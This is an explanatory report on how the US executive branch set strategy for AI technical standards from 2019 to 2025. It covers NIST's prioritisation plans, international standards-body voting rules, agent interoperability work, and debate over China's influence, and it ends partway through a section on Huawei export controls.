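# US executive branch strategy on AI standards and countering China, 2019–2025

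## How technical standards are made and what the US government does in the process

Technical standards are documents that set out agreed ways to name, build, test or manage a technology. Between 2019 and 2025 the US executive branch published four documents on how it would influence artificial intelligence (AI) standards and respond to China's part in writing them. The White House issued two, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued the other two. NIST is a non-regulatory Commerce Department agency that does measurement research and coordinates federal work on AI standards.

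1. The 2019 plan is NIST's *U.S. Leadership in AI* (2019), submitted on August 9, 2019. Executive Order 13859 of February 11, 2019 directed the Commerce Department to produce it through NIST. Its purpose is to help federal agencies decide which AI standards efforts to join and how deeply.
2. The 2023 strategy is the White House's *United States Government National Standards Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023), published in May 2023. It names no executive order or statute as its trigger. Its purpose is to strengthen the US position in international standards for a range of technologies, AI among them.
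3. The 2024 plan is NIST's *A Plan for Global Engagement on AI Standards* (2024), numbered NIST AI 100-5 and published in July 2024. Section 11(b) of Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023 required it. Its purpose is to guide work on AI standards with foreign governments, companies and experts.
4. The Action Plan is *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published on July 23, 2025. Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025 called for it. Its purpose is to secure US dominance in AI as a whole, and standards take up a small part of it.

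### From research to adoption

Both NIST plans take their definition of a standard from a vocabulary guide by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two global bodies whose members are national standards organizations. Under that definition, a standard is "a document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body," that gives rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. A company's internal safety policy does not qualify because nobody outside the company agreed to it and no recognized body approved it.

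ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers how an organization of any size governs the AI it builds or uses. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), calls for an AI policy, clear responsibilities, risk assessments, assessments of a system's impact, internal audits and regular management reviews. It leaves the choice of specific management processes to the organization. A certificate under the standard is therefore evidence of an organization's procedures, but provides little evidence of how well any particular model performs.

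Work on a standard starts well before anyone proposes one. NIST describes a first phase of technical research and pilot experiments, which shows what is worth standardizing. A committee that starts before the science is ready may produce a useless or even harmful standard, but if it waits too long, dominant firms may have already built their infrastructure around something else. For ISO/IEC 42001, the groundwork was largely conceptual. The responsible committee published an overview of trustworthiness in AI in 2020 and, in 2022, a standard on AI terminology that supplies many of ISO/IEC 42001's definitions. ISO/IEC 42001 also uses the same clause structure as ISO's earlier management standards on subjects such as quality and security.

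The formal process then involves a series of votes, which ISO describes in its guide to voting. A proposal goes to the national bodies on the relevant committee for three months. A simple majority of the participating members (countries that take an active part in the committee) must approve it, and at least five of them must actively support it and nominate experts. The committee for AI is SC 42, a joint ISO and IEC subcommittee created in October 2017.

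A working group of experts next writes the draft. Its members act independently rather than as national delegates, and they revise the text until they agree on the best technical solution. The draft then returns to the committee, where national bodies comment and vote, sometimes on several versions. After that, it goes to all ISO members for three months, and they have two months to vote yes or no on the final version. The final vote on ISO/IEC 42001 ran from October 6 to December 1, 2023. Genorma's catalogue entry, *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2023), gives December 18 as the publication date.

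To pass each of the last two ballots, a text needs votes in favor from at least two-thirds of the committee's participating members, and no more than a quarter of all votes cast can be negative. If 30 participating members and 20 other countries vote, the text needs 20 of the 30 participating members in favor, and 13 negative votes from any of the 50 countries will stop it. Blocking a standard therefore requires a coalition, though a modest one is enough.

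A draft that loses a ballot can still pass later. In September 2007, national bodies voting in JTC 1, the parent committee of SC 42, rejected draft standard 29500, which described the file format behind Microsoft Office. They met to work through the comments and then had 30 days to change their votes. Quality Digest reported that the draft passed with 75 percent of participating members in favor and 14 percent of all votes against.

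After ISO and IEC publish a standard, countries and companies still have to adopt it. India issued an identical national standard in July 2024, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024). Slovenia published the European version in May 2026, according to iTeh Standards' catalogue entry *Information technology* (2026). Companies then need guidance, test data and ways of checking that they comply. It is hard to establish how many companies follow a given standard. NIST notes that most standards bodies do not track the effects of their work, and that sales and downloads are loose proxies at best. The number of published standards is therefore weak evidence of a country's influence.

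### Who decides in each body

Only national bodies vote in ISO and the IEC. The US member is the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private nonprofit whose members include companies, professional societies, government agencies, and consumer and labor groups. Technical advisory groups do the detailed work for the United States. When ISO/IEC 42001 came out, SC 42 had 63 member countries, more than a third of them developing nations, according to ANSI's *Using AI Responsibly* (2023). ANSI also runs the secretariats of SC 42 and JTC 1, which gives it administrative duties but no extra vote.

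Large economies and large companies therefore have their best chance to influence a standard while it is being drafted. A firm that can spare good engineers for several years and bring a workable text can settle much of the wording before any country votes.

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional society, has no national delegations. Under the *Standards Board Bylaws* of its standards association, IEEE SA, each project uses one of two methods. In the individual method, experts participate based on their own qualifications. In the entity method, companies, universities and government agencies appoint representatives, who may act on instructions. The Standards Board gives final approval by a vote of 75 percent of the voting members present.

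The bylaws also forbid dominance by any person, organization or interest group. If the board finds dominance, it merges the dominating parties' votes into one by default. The entity method defines control of a company as owning more than half its stock or having the power to appoint most of its directors. Two private companies that follow the same government's industrial policy would therefore count as two voters, unless the board found that they were dominating the work together.

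Governments belong to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, as member states, and companies can join as "Sector Members". Most ITU standards go through a fast-track process that has existed since 2001, in which member states and Sector Members have equal opportunities, according to ITU's *Standards approval*. A draft goes out for four weeks of comment and is approved if nobody raises anything beyond editorial corrections. Approval takes about two months on average. Texts with policy or regulatory implications go through the slower traditional approval process, according to a draft ITU rule, and governments make the decision in that process.

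The choice of venue can therefore affect whose proposal is adopted. A company with strong technology but little diplomatic support has its best chance in IEEE, where no government holds a reserved seat. A government with many friendly governments behind it but few leading firms does better in ISO, and better still under the ITU's traditional approval process. Engineers could judge a facial recognition proposal in one body, while diplomats judge the same proposal in another. This is why the US government, in its 2023 strategy, accuses China of steering work toward favorable bodies, and why US officials care where a project starts as well as what it contains.

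### How a voluntary standard acquires force

Following ISO/IEC 42001 is voluntary unless a government requires it in a regulation or a buyer requires it in a contract. On the cover of the final draft, reviewers were asked to consider that national regulations might one day refer to the text.

Trade law also pushes governments to use international standards. Under Article 2.4 of the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, member governments must use a relevant international standard as a basis for their technical regulations if one exists or is about to be completed, unless it would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Technical regulations are mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or how it is made. A country whose preferred approach becomes the international standard therefore gains some influence over other countries' laws, and its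 exporters gain grounds for complaint when those laws depart from the standard.

The agreement does not list the bodies whose standards count as international. A WTO committee adopted principles on the question in 2000, and the US government holds that a standard may qualify if its developers followed them. Under that reading, standards from a private society such as IEEE could qualify as well as those from ISO. The agreement does not cover services, which is an important limit because much AI reaches its users as an online service. It also does not cover government purchasing, but governments that have joined the WTO's Agreement on Government Procurement must base technical specifications on international standards where appropriate and where such standards exist.

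When a standard includes a company's patented technology, other manufacturers must license it, and the fees help pay for further research. Mobile telephony is the clearest example. The White House credits the American company Qualcomm with the 1990s proposal that became the basis of 3G standards, and the Japanese operator NTT Docomo with the proposal that became LTE.

AI only partly fits this precedent. Phones from different makers need a shared protocol to communicate, but AI systems often work without standardized interfaces. NIST therefore says AI standards tend to follow technologies that are already gaining adoption. These standards define terms, measurement methods and governance norms. Companies and countries stand to gain influence over the tests and procedures that regulators and customers will later require, more than royalties.

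### The American and Chinese systems

Private organizations write most standards in the United States, and federal agencies are participants and customers. Congress put this arrangement into law in section 12(d) of the *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995*, which President Clinton signed on March 7, 1996, according to NIST's *NTTAA Reports*. The law requires federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies to carry out their policies, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that does not use them must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and rulemaking.

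The duty to help write standards is weaker. Agencies must consult the private standards bodies, but they are required to take part only when doing so serves the public interest and fits their missions, priorities and budgets. An agency short of money or staff can lawfully stay away, so later promises of deeper federal engagement depend partly on agencies' resources.

OMB's *Circular No. A-119*, last revised in January 2016, turns the statute into working rules. It defines a voluntary consensus standards body by five attributes:

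- openness to interested parties;
- a balance of interests, with no single one dominating;
- due process, including time to review drafts and a fair way of resolving objections;
- an appeals process; and
- consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity.

Patent holders must also make any technology included in a standard available on non-discriminatory terms, either free or for a reasonable royalty. Agencies should prefer performance standards, which state a required result, over prescriptive ones, which dictate a design. Agencies keep a good deal of discretion, because "impractical" covers any standard that would fail to meet an agency's needs, and an agency may write its own standard where no suitable consensus standard exists.

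The government has several tools for influencing standards. Agencies send experts to standards committees and tell the committees what the government needs. They pay for research, including the measurement work that precedes a standard. They also cite finished standards in purchases and regulations, and citing a voluntary standard in a regulation can make it compulsory. NIST coordinates this work through an interagency committee, which has a working group on AI. None of these tools lets officials order a company to propose a standard or attend a meeting.

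The state has a larger role in setting standards in China than in the United States. The Standardization Administration of China, a government agency, holds the seat in ISO and the IEC that ANSI holds for the United States. China's 2017 Standardization Law recognizes national, industry, local, association and enterprise standards. As a rule, only national standards may be mandatory, chiefly those that protect health, safety, security or the environment. Chinese companies and associations can write their own standards, but within a system the state plans.

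The main statement of that plan is the National Standardization Development Outline, which the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, issued in October 2021. Its goals for 2025 were to move from a government-led supply of standards toward equal roles for government and the market, cut the average time to write a national standard to under 18 months, and convert at least 85 percent of international standards into national ones. These goals would make the system less top-down by giving the market more room and tying China more closely to ISO and IEC texts, but party and state leaders still set the targets, and officials answer for meeting them.

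American officials emphasize the state's role in Chinese standard-setting, though they are describing a competitor. NIST writes that governments with top-down systems may direct organizations to develop particular standards, fund national delegations and host meetings, and that a larger government role gives them more leverage to use standards for geopolitical influence. NIST also contrasts the United States' reliance on the private sector with the approaches of both China and the European Union. State involvement is a matter of degree, and some of America's closest allies are nearer the middle of the range than the United States is.

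## How the 2019 and 2024 plans choose which AI standards to work on

Federal officials cannot order companies to join a standards committee, so much of the government's influence depends on which projects its own experts join. In its 2019 plan, NIST gave agencies a procedure for choosing projects and let each one set its own priorities. In its 2024 plan, NIST ranked topics by urgency and readiness for standardization.

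### The 2019 plan leaves the choice to agencies

NIST held a workshop in May 2019, released a draft in July, and heard from more than 40 organizations, according to NIST's *Plan Outlines Priorities for Federal Agency Engagement in AI Standards Development*. The final plan focuses on nine areas: concepts and terminology, data and knowledge, human interactions, metrics, networking, performance testing and reporting, safety, risk management, and trustworthiness.

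NIST found that approved standards were already available in eight of the nine areas. Standards for the ninth, trustworthiness, were still in development. NIST uses the term to cover accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security.

The other eight areas look more mature than they were because NIST counted standards that committees had written for other technologies, such as a general standard on information security risk and a guide to wireless communication in vehicles. SC 42 had published only three documents by then, all on big data. NIST also judged that safety, risk management and parts of trustworthiness were still in their formative stages and would benefit from more research.

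The plan does not rank the nine areas, and it deliberately favors no standards body. NIST reasoned that federal policy leaves each agency to decide according to its own needs, and that new standards initiatives keep appearing in a fast-moving field. Agencies should look for projects with an open, inclusive and consensus-based process, and for standards that work across borders without locking in particular products. NIST then sets out five steps for an agency:

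1. Identify how AI can further the agency's mission.
2. Learn the laws, policies and resources that apply to federal standards work.
3. Survey existing standards and related tools, and look for gaps.
4. Use existing standards where they are appropriate.
5. Help develop new ones where they are not, after coordinating with other agencies, choosing a level of engagement and training staff.

The four levels of engagement are monitoring, participating, influencing and leading. Each agency must first work out how AI will affect its work, and the rest of the procedure depends on this step because an agency that does not know what it wants from AI has little basis for choosing a committee. The Department of Transportation and the Food and Drug Administration had already done this, but NIST saw an urgent need for every agency to do the same.

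NIST also made four recommendations to the government as a whole. The first was to build up knowledge, leadership and coordination on standards through steps such as a federal standards coordinator and a career path for standards staff. The second was to fund research on how to incorporate trustworthiness into standards. The third was to expand partnerships with the private sector and join projects early, when committees settle scope and leadership. The fourth was to promote US priorities abroad, work with like-minded countries and track foreign governments' strategies.

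The main text of the 2019 plan never mentions China. It refers to "some governments" that manage standards work more centrally and use it to support domestic industry, "sometimes at the expense of a competitive, open marketplace." NIST wanted officials to pay special attention to this, but proposed no measures against any particular country. The 2024 plan mentions China only once, in an appendix, alongside the European Union.

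### The 2024 plan ranks topics by readiness

NIST began the 2024 plan with four desired outcomes. It wanted AI standards that are scientifically sound and easy to adopt, that reflect the needs of people around the world, and that come from an open, consensus-driven process. It also wanted the work to strengthen international relationships. These goals describe good standards work in general, but they would not help an official choose between watermarking and interpretability. For that, NIST used four criteria:

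- Experts and other stakeholders widely recognize a well-defined need for an international standard.
- Global involvement would substantially improve the standard's speed, quality, relevance or adoption.
- Timely delivery would make the standard significantly more useful, for example as a foundation for later ones.
- The necessary scientific work exists or can be strengthened.

NIST applied the criteria qualitatively, without scores or weights, and sorted the topics into three tiers.

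| Tier | Topics |
|---|---|
| Urgently needed and ready for standardization | Terminology; measurement methods and metrics; origins of digital content; risk-based management; security and privacy; transparency about systems and data; training data practices; incident response and recovery |
| Needed, but requiring more scientific work or maturity | Resource consumption of AI models; conformity assessment (checking that a standard has been met); datasets for testing |
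| Needed, but requiring significant foundational work | Interpretability and explainability; arrangements for people and AI systems to work together; measurement of AI hardware |

Standards for tracking the origins of digital content show how the criteria apply. The need is clear because people want to know whether an image or recording came from an AI system. Global involvement matters because a photograph may pass through a Japanese camera, American editing software and a European news site, which must all be able to read the same record of its origin. Timing matters because a common format is most useful if it exists before companies build incompatible ones.

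The available techniques differ on the fourth criterion. One attaches metadata to a file to record where it came from and how it has changed. NIST thought this might be mature enough to standardize, and work was already under way. Another, watermarking, embeds a signal in the content itself. NIST wanted more study of how well watermarking works across different kinds of media. Both techniques appear in the top tier because NIST ranked broad topics and then discussed the less mature parts of each.

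Interpretability is in the bottom tier. People clearly need help making sense of AI outputs, and researchers have proposed many techniques for explaining them, but they have not established how useful those techniques are or for what purposes. A standard written too early could require companies to produce explanations that help nobody. NIST also suggested considering whether testing and transparency could bring similar benefits, in which case an interpretability standard would matter less.

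The ranking is more useful for deciding what to postpone than what to do first. Eight of the 14 topics are in the top tier, and NIST does not rank those eight. Several of the eight also include parts that NIST considered not ready, such as red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) in the measurement topic.

### What commenters wanted and what NIST changed

NIST published a draft of the plan in April 2024 and received 57 comments, including from OpenAI, Microsoft, Lockheed Martin, the Electronic Privacy Information Center and a group of state attorneys general.

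Business Roundtable, an association of more than 200 chief executives, supported the draft overall but wanted it to emphasize the American collaborative model more. It asked NIST to stress the importance of working with industry at a speed that would help innovation. It also wanted new guidance to be consistent with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from January 2023.

The final text largely meets these requests. NIST emphasizes that US standards bodies are mainly private and the government is one participant among many. It recommends considering existing ways to shorten the development process. It also treats the framework as a guiding document, although the executive order behind the plan already required that.

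According to Business Roundtable, the draft said that both foreign friends and adversaries take a top-down approach, and that such processes are slow. The final text describes top-down systems but omits both remarks. Business Roundtable also wanted stricter standards for the highest-risk uses of AI. NIST did not adopt that principle, though it kept risk management in the top tier.

Other people whom NIST consulted were concerned that most participants in AI standards bodies come from industry, with large technology companies the most active. Small firms, universities, civil society groups and poorer countries are much less involved. This is a problem for a plan meant to make standards both industry-led and globally representative. NIST's answer was training, translation and financial support, which can lower the cost of taking part but cannot make up for small firms having fewer staff.

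NIST reissued the plan in April 2025, after the change of administration, with what it describes as minor editorial updates, so the tiers and criteria appear to remain policy. The change of administration was more likely to affect the follow-up report on priority actions, which the original plan promised to the president within 180 days. That deadline fell in late January 2025, days after President Biden left office.

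### From a priority to a seat on the committee

Once an agency has chosen a topic, it must decide how much effort to spend on it. Take an agency that handles photographs as evidence and wants reliable metadata about their origins. The four levels in the 2019 plan would mean roughly the following:

- For monitoring, an employee follows the drafts and warns colleagues about changes that affect the agency.
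- For participating, the agency comments on drafts and explains what its investigators need. It may also send an observer to the committee.
- For influencing, its experts build relationships with camera makers, software companies and foreign participants. They might offer test results showing whether the metadata survives editing.
- For leading, an employee edits the standard, convenes the group or acts as its liaison with another committee. An official may also serve on the standards body's board.

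Neither plan matches these levels to the three tiers, but together they suggest a sensible division. It makes most sense for the agency to lead on metadata, where a committee can already write a useful standard. On watermarking, the agency would do better to fund tests while monitoring the drafts. On interpretability, funding research is likely to achieve more than joining a committee.

In response to the 2019 call for coordination, NIST became the federal AI standards coordinator. In that role, it collects information on agencies' priorities and recommends where they should engage. NIST also runs the interagency working group on AI standards, and on March 1, 2022, it delivered a report to Congress on agencies' progress in carrying out the 2019 plan. According to *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives* (Schlenoff, 2026), both the coordinator role and the working group continued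 in mid-2026.

Coordination has not removed the limits on staff and money. Even when a coordinator tells an agency that a project matters, the agency still has to release an engineer to attend the meetings. In 2024 NIST asked agencies to set aside resources for standards work, include it in staff expectations and create incentives for it. It had made a similar request in 2019.

### The shortage of measurement standards

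By June 2024, SC 42 had published 28 projects and had 33 more in progress. NIST counted only three of the published projects (about 11 percent) and four of those in progress (about 12 percent) as focused on measurement, so finishing the remaining projects would barely have changed the overall share. The measurement projects covered subjects such as classification performance, data quality and the robustness of neural networks. None covered how to measure the effects of deployed AI systems on society.

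The count is a rough guide, since one good test method may be more useful than several overviews. The shortage still matters because many other standards depend on measurement. For example, a management standard can require a company to assess its system for bias. Without an agreed method, two companies can run different tests and both report good results that a buyer cannot compare. The shortage also makes performance standards, which US policy prefers, harder to write, because a committee cannot set a required result until it knows how to measure it.

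NIST's test methods for emergency response robots, including ground vehicles and drones, are an example of how this work can succeed. A committee of the standards body ASTM International adopted them. Buyers can use the results to compare robots, and developers can use them to find weaknesses in their machines. NIST noted that such efforts each cover only one domain, and that AI needs comparable tests in many more.

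Progress on general AI measurement has been slow. In 2024 NIST placed the subject in its top tier, partly because it had a publication forthcoming, AI 200-2. The first public draft appeared two years later, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). The draft describes a four-stage method for organizations to design their own evaluations, and NIST took comments on it until October 6, 2026. The delay suggests that at least part of the top tier was less ready than the tier's title implied.

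NIST's main attempt to speed up standards development is its "zero drafts" pilot, announced in March 2025. A zero draft is a detailed preliminary text that NIST prepares with public input and submits to a standards body as a proposal. Dunietz's *AI Standards Zero Drafts* describes the project as a pre-standardization effort meant to feed into formal standards work. The standards body would begin with a developed text instead of a short proposal, and people who could not attend its meetings would have had a chance to comment.

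NIST chose two of the four topics it had offered: documentation of AI models and datasets, and testing and evaluation. It set aside terminology for AI systems and technical measures for synthetic content, though both are in the top tier of the 2024 plan. NIST based its choice on public input and a wish to avoid overlap with existing projects, so the choice does not mean that it had stopped considering the other two topics important.

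The documentation draft is further along. NIST took comments on an early version, the *Extended Outline* (2025), until October 17, 2025. It released the first full draft in July 2026, with comments due by September 16. This draft lists the information developers should or could publish about their models and datasets. NIST plans to submit the final draft to a standards body, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

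The testing draft was still an outline at the end of July 2026, although NIST had set September 12, 2025 as the deadline for comments to be considered in the first full text. NIST intends it as a general framework for planning tests and does not plan to focus on specific methods, so others will still have to write the tests, and the draft will do less to close the measurement gap than its subject suggests.

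The pilot produced its first full draft 16 months after it was announced. A standards body must then accept the proposal and will probably change the text before approving it. The pilot has given more people a chance to comment, but it is too early to say whether it saves time.

### AI agents and the timing of standards

In 2024 NIST described AI standards as mostly "trailing edge", meaning that they follow the technology, because AI systems often work without shared interfaces. This argument does not fit AI agents well, since they use other software to carry out multi-step tasks. An agent may need access to a calendar, a company database and another firm's agent, and a shared interface makes each connection easier. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol, which connects AI systems to tools and data, in November 2024. Google released Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between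 agents, in April 2025. NIST had named reusable plugins for language models as one kind of interface that might eventually need a standard.

On February 17, 2026, NIST warned in *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* that innovators could face "a fragmented ecosystem and stunted adoption" if AI agents were unreliable or could not work together.

NIST was wrong to the extent that it expected AI to work without common interfaces, but it has been right about the timing so far. Companies wrote the agent protocols before any formal committee did. A company's protocol can be open and widely used without being a consensus standard, and Schlenoff reported in 2026 that "no consensus standards yet exist for agents."

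Arriving late is also riskier for protocols than for terminology. A committee can easily revise a definition, but once enough companies have built products around a protocol, the committee may have little choice except to approve what the market leaders already use. Many respondents to NIST's work on agent identity seem to accept this, since a main theme of their feedback was to build on existing protocols.

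The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which replaced the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025, runs NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) with other parts of NIST and the National Science Foundation. The initiative sets out three lines of work. First, NIST identifies gaps and writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry standards. Second, it looks for barriers to compatible protocols, while the National Science Foundation invests in open-source development. Third, NIST researches security and ways to establish an agent's identity. The support for open-source work follows NIST's 2019 recommendation to go beyond traditional standards committees.

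NIST (2026) reported about 400 submissions on agent security by late March and listed guidelines on the subject as upcoming. A paper on agent identity and authorization drew more than 600 emails, according to Schlenoff. Respondents wanted practical help with agents that work across organizations or delegate tasks to one another. NIST planned to publish a summary of the feedback, then a project description, and eventually a practice guide with sample system designs.

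NIST was still explaining the basic approach that fall. In August, Fisher (2026) argued in *Back to the Future* that agents need a strong identity foundation, and Booth (2026) continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*. Also in October, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which gives ten voluntary practices for handling incidents while companies train and evaluate advanced agents. By then CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

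Companies can use these documents while formal standards are missing, and the documents could supply material for a later proposal. But they are still guidance from US agencies, so foreign governments have had no vote on them and have less reason to adopt them than to adopt an international standard.

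## The 2023 strategy: its charges against China and its remedies

NIST's plans barely mention China, but the White House named it in the 2023 strategy as a competitor that undermines fair standard-setting. AI is one of the strategy's eight priority technologies, along with communications, semiconductors, biotechnology, positioning and timing services, digital identity, clean energy and quantum technology. Most of the charges, remedies and evidence therefore concern standards in general.

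### Three charges against China

The White House makes three specific charges:

- China uses foreign investment and economic pressure to win support for its proposals.
- China steers work toward the standards bodies where it has the most influence.
- In some sectors, China promotes prescriptive standards to entrench its market position, often through proxy companies and regardless of technical merit.

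The White House gives no examples. It also hedges the charges about economic pressure and steering by writing that China "is seen as" doing these things, but does not say by whom.

Economic pressure would be hard to detect in a standards committee. Suppose a country whose ports depend on Chinese loans votes for a Chinese proposal on cargo data, although it sent no experts and didn't comment on the draft. Its delegates may have felt pressure, but they may also have liked the text or expected to buy Chinese equipment anyway. Outsiders cannot easily look for a pattern because standards bodies publish too little about votes and proposals, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (2024).

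In the clearest reported case of pressure, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that unnamed officials had told Chinese participants in at least two telecom standards meetings to vote for a proposal by the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, whatever its merit. TelecomTV's *New report claims Beijing tries to “manipulate” the ITU* recounts the episode. The Federation of American Scientists' *Strengthening U.S. Engagement in International Standards Bodies* (2021) also accuses China of coercing its companies to vote as a bloc. Such pressure would seriously breach the norms of standards work, but it is not evidence that Chinese investment buys foreign votes.

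Steering would mean taking a proposal to a body where friendly governments have votes, even if the best engineers meet elsewhere. The evidence for this charge is strongest at ITU-T, the part of the ITU that writes telecommunications standards. Chinese companies' share of annual contributions there rose from 4 percent in 2002 to 55 percent in 2021, according to a dataset cited by the United States Studies Centre. However, companies with strong telecom technology would contribute heavily there even if nobody had steered them.

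If a prescriptive proposal favored one company's design, other committee members could compare the text with the company's products and ask why competing designs wouldn't meet the standard. To show that the company was a proxy for the state, they would also need evidence that the state had directed it. China has offered companies subsidies or tax credits based on how many experts they send or proposals they submit, and such rewards could produce many weak proposals even if no one planned to capture a market.

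China has openly won two recent disputes at ISO. In June 2025, according to the Department of Commerce, ISO approved a subcommittee on express courier services that China's standards agency had promoted over US opposition. The United States also opposed a Chinese proposal for a subcommittee on ports and terminals, citing cyber and port security, but ISO has since formed the subcommittee. China evidently found enough support to overcome the US objections, as ISO's rules allow. In January 2026 the United States set up an advisory group to take part in the courier subcommittee.

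### Counting posts and proposals

The White House's figures measure American presence in standards bodies more than Chinese conduct. The United States held 10 percent fewer ISO leadership positions in 2021 than in 2016. NIST data from 2019 on selected committees showed that American organizations led participation in IEEE but were far behind in ITU-T. The White House thought the decline in leadership was beginning to reverse because an American had been elected ITU Secretary-General, but one election at the ITU is weak evidence of a change across hundreds of posts at ISO.

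The United States Studies Centre, a research center in Sydney, counted Chinese-held posts using annual reports, archived web pages and institutional data. Its main figures cover secretariats, which run committees, and convenorships, which lead working groups.

| Measure | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese secretariats and convenorships in ISO | 21 in 1998 | 373 in 2023 |
| ISO committees in which China participates | 465 in 2005 | 763 in 2024 |
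| Chinese secretariats in the IEC | 6 in 2012 | 15 in 2024 |

China ranked third in ISO leadership in 2023 and sixth in the IEC in 2024, well behind Germany (38 IEC secretariats) and the United States (27). Members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, still held 84 percent of ISO leadership posts in 2023, while China held roughly 12 percent.

The center also compared posts with patents and scientific articles. China had fewer posts than its output of either would predict, and several European countries had more. Chinese subsidies may inflate the country's patent and article counts, so this comparison is rough. The data also record each expert's country but not their employer. An American company with offices in five countries could support experts in several national delegations.

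China's market regulator published larger numbers in 2025. It reported that during the current five-year plan, China had taken on 26 new secretariats, 30 new chairs and 486 new convenorships, submitted 880 proposals and led the development of 532 international standards (GMT8 Press, 2025). These figures are the government's own account of its success. They also count new roles over several years, so they cannot be compared directly with the number of posts China held in ISO in 2023.

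Less information is available on AI. More than 100 Chinese experts were registered in SC 42 in December 2025, according to *SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting* (2026) by SESEC, a European standards expert's office in China. Registration shows little about an expert's participation, which may range from drafting half a standard to never speaking.

SESEC (2025) reported that a working group of China's national AI standards committee had led six international standards and submitted two proposals. Even if all six were SC 42 standards, they would make up at most about a fifth of SC 42's output, which would be substantial influence but well short of control.

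### How serious is the threat?

The skeptics accept that Chinese participation has grown, but they see most of the growth as normal for a large economy. The Atlantic Council's *Standardizing the future* (2021) judged Chinese representation "far from reaching a disproportionate level." *Will China Set Global Tech Standards*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, describes the reality as "much more mundane" than talk of domination suggests. It argues that Chinese policy has mainly given Chinese organizations more means and reasons to take part. It treats the coordinated Chinese effort on 5G as an exception that depended on a real technical lead.

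Exovera's *A New “Great Game?”* (2022), a study that NIST commissioned at the direction of Congress, largely supports the skeptics. According to the United States Studies Centre, the American companies questioned for the study considered ISO and IEC rules robust and saw little increase in effective Chinese influence, even though China participated more and made more proposals. Participants in ITU-T, however, complained of weak procedures and dozens of "low-quality proposals" that clogged committees.

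Those who find the threat serious reply that China can gain a lot without breaking any rules. *Standardisation in practice*, from the Dutch think tank Clingendael, describes how China builds leadership in committees, hosts important meetings and prepares full technical proposals before others do, while "remaining formally compliant." This reply is strong because a committee can follow every procedure and still start from a draft that suits one country's companies. According to *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization*, US officials have testified that the growing number of posts held by Huawei affiliates may lead to standards that disadvantage American companies.

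The skeptics argue that other countries should compete in the same way. CSET recommends giving domestic participants similar support, and the Atlantic Council wants more government investment in technology that could win on quality. It also warns the United States against repeating what it sees as China's mistake of seeking technological leadership by influencing standards bodies.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as unfair. There is plenty of evidence that China subsidizes participation, but little public evidence outside telecommunications that it coerces foreign delegates or defeats better technology. The skeptics have the better case on AI for now, since SC 42 works under ISO and IEC rules. The United States Studies Centre also sees no capture of ISO or the IEC yet, but warns that it could happen.

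### Four objectives and eight lines of effort

Both sides of this debate want broader participation, and the White House's remedies are mostly designed to achieve it.

| How US influence is meant to grow | Objective | Lines of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Americans bring better technical proposals | Investment | 1. Fund research that supports standards<br>2. Support standards on risk, security and resilience |
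| More Americans take part and lead | Participation | 3. Remove barriers for companies<br>4. Improve communication between government and the private sector<br>5. Increase US and partner representation and leadership |
| More Americans have the necessary skills | Workforce | 6. Train people for standards work |
| More countries support the US approach | Integrity and inclusivity | 7. Coordinate with allies and partners<br>8. Help emerging economies and small firms take part |

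To support its call for investment, the White House credited federal research with helping to produce successful standards such as Wi-Fi and the C programming language. It also cited a 2024 budget request with $210 billion for research and development, though only a small part of that money would fund standards work. A more targeted measure was to let recipients of federal research grants count standards work as part of their projects where appropriate.

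The participation measures address the reasons companies stay out of standards work. Some think their technology is too new to standardize or worry about revealing trade secrets. Others have more urgent uses for their engineers, and newer companies may not know that a relevant committee exists. The White House proposed technology roadmaps, clearer signals about the government's interests, and shorter visa waits for people attending priority meetings in the United States.

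Researchers also have weak incentives to train in standards work, since they get less recognition for a standard than for a patent or publication. The White House proposed university courses, training for government staff and a Standards Center of Excellence led by organizations outside the federal government.

To build support abroad, officials would share information with the European Union and join a network of like-minded governments. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) would help train experts from emerging economies, including in coalition building. This training could bring useful knowledge into committees that rich countries dominate, though it would also give the United States more potential allies in votes.

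None of the eight lines of effort includes a way to detect whether a government has bought or coerced support. To help detect this, the United States Studies Centre suggests that standards bodies publish more data on votes, proposals and contributions. Researchers could then test the White House's charges and check whether the United States uses similar pressure.

### How export controls discouraged American participation

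US policy created one of the barriers the White House wanted to remove. On May 16, 2019, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Huawei to its Entity List. Companies then needed a license to send Huawei anything covered by US export rules, including technology. An engineer who explained a technical proposal at a meeting with Huawei staff could therefore be breaking the law.

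BIS describes its attempts to fix the problem in the Federal Register (2024):

- On May 22, 2019, it issued a temporary license that let American companies work on 5G standards alongside Huawei. It later extended the license through August 13, 2020.
- On June 18, 2020, it allowed companies to release certain low-level technology to Huawei and its listed affiliates for standards work. Affiliates covered by the rule numbered 114, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Huawei Export Restrictions Revised* (2020).
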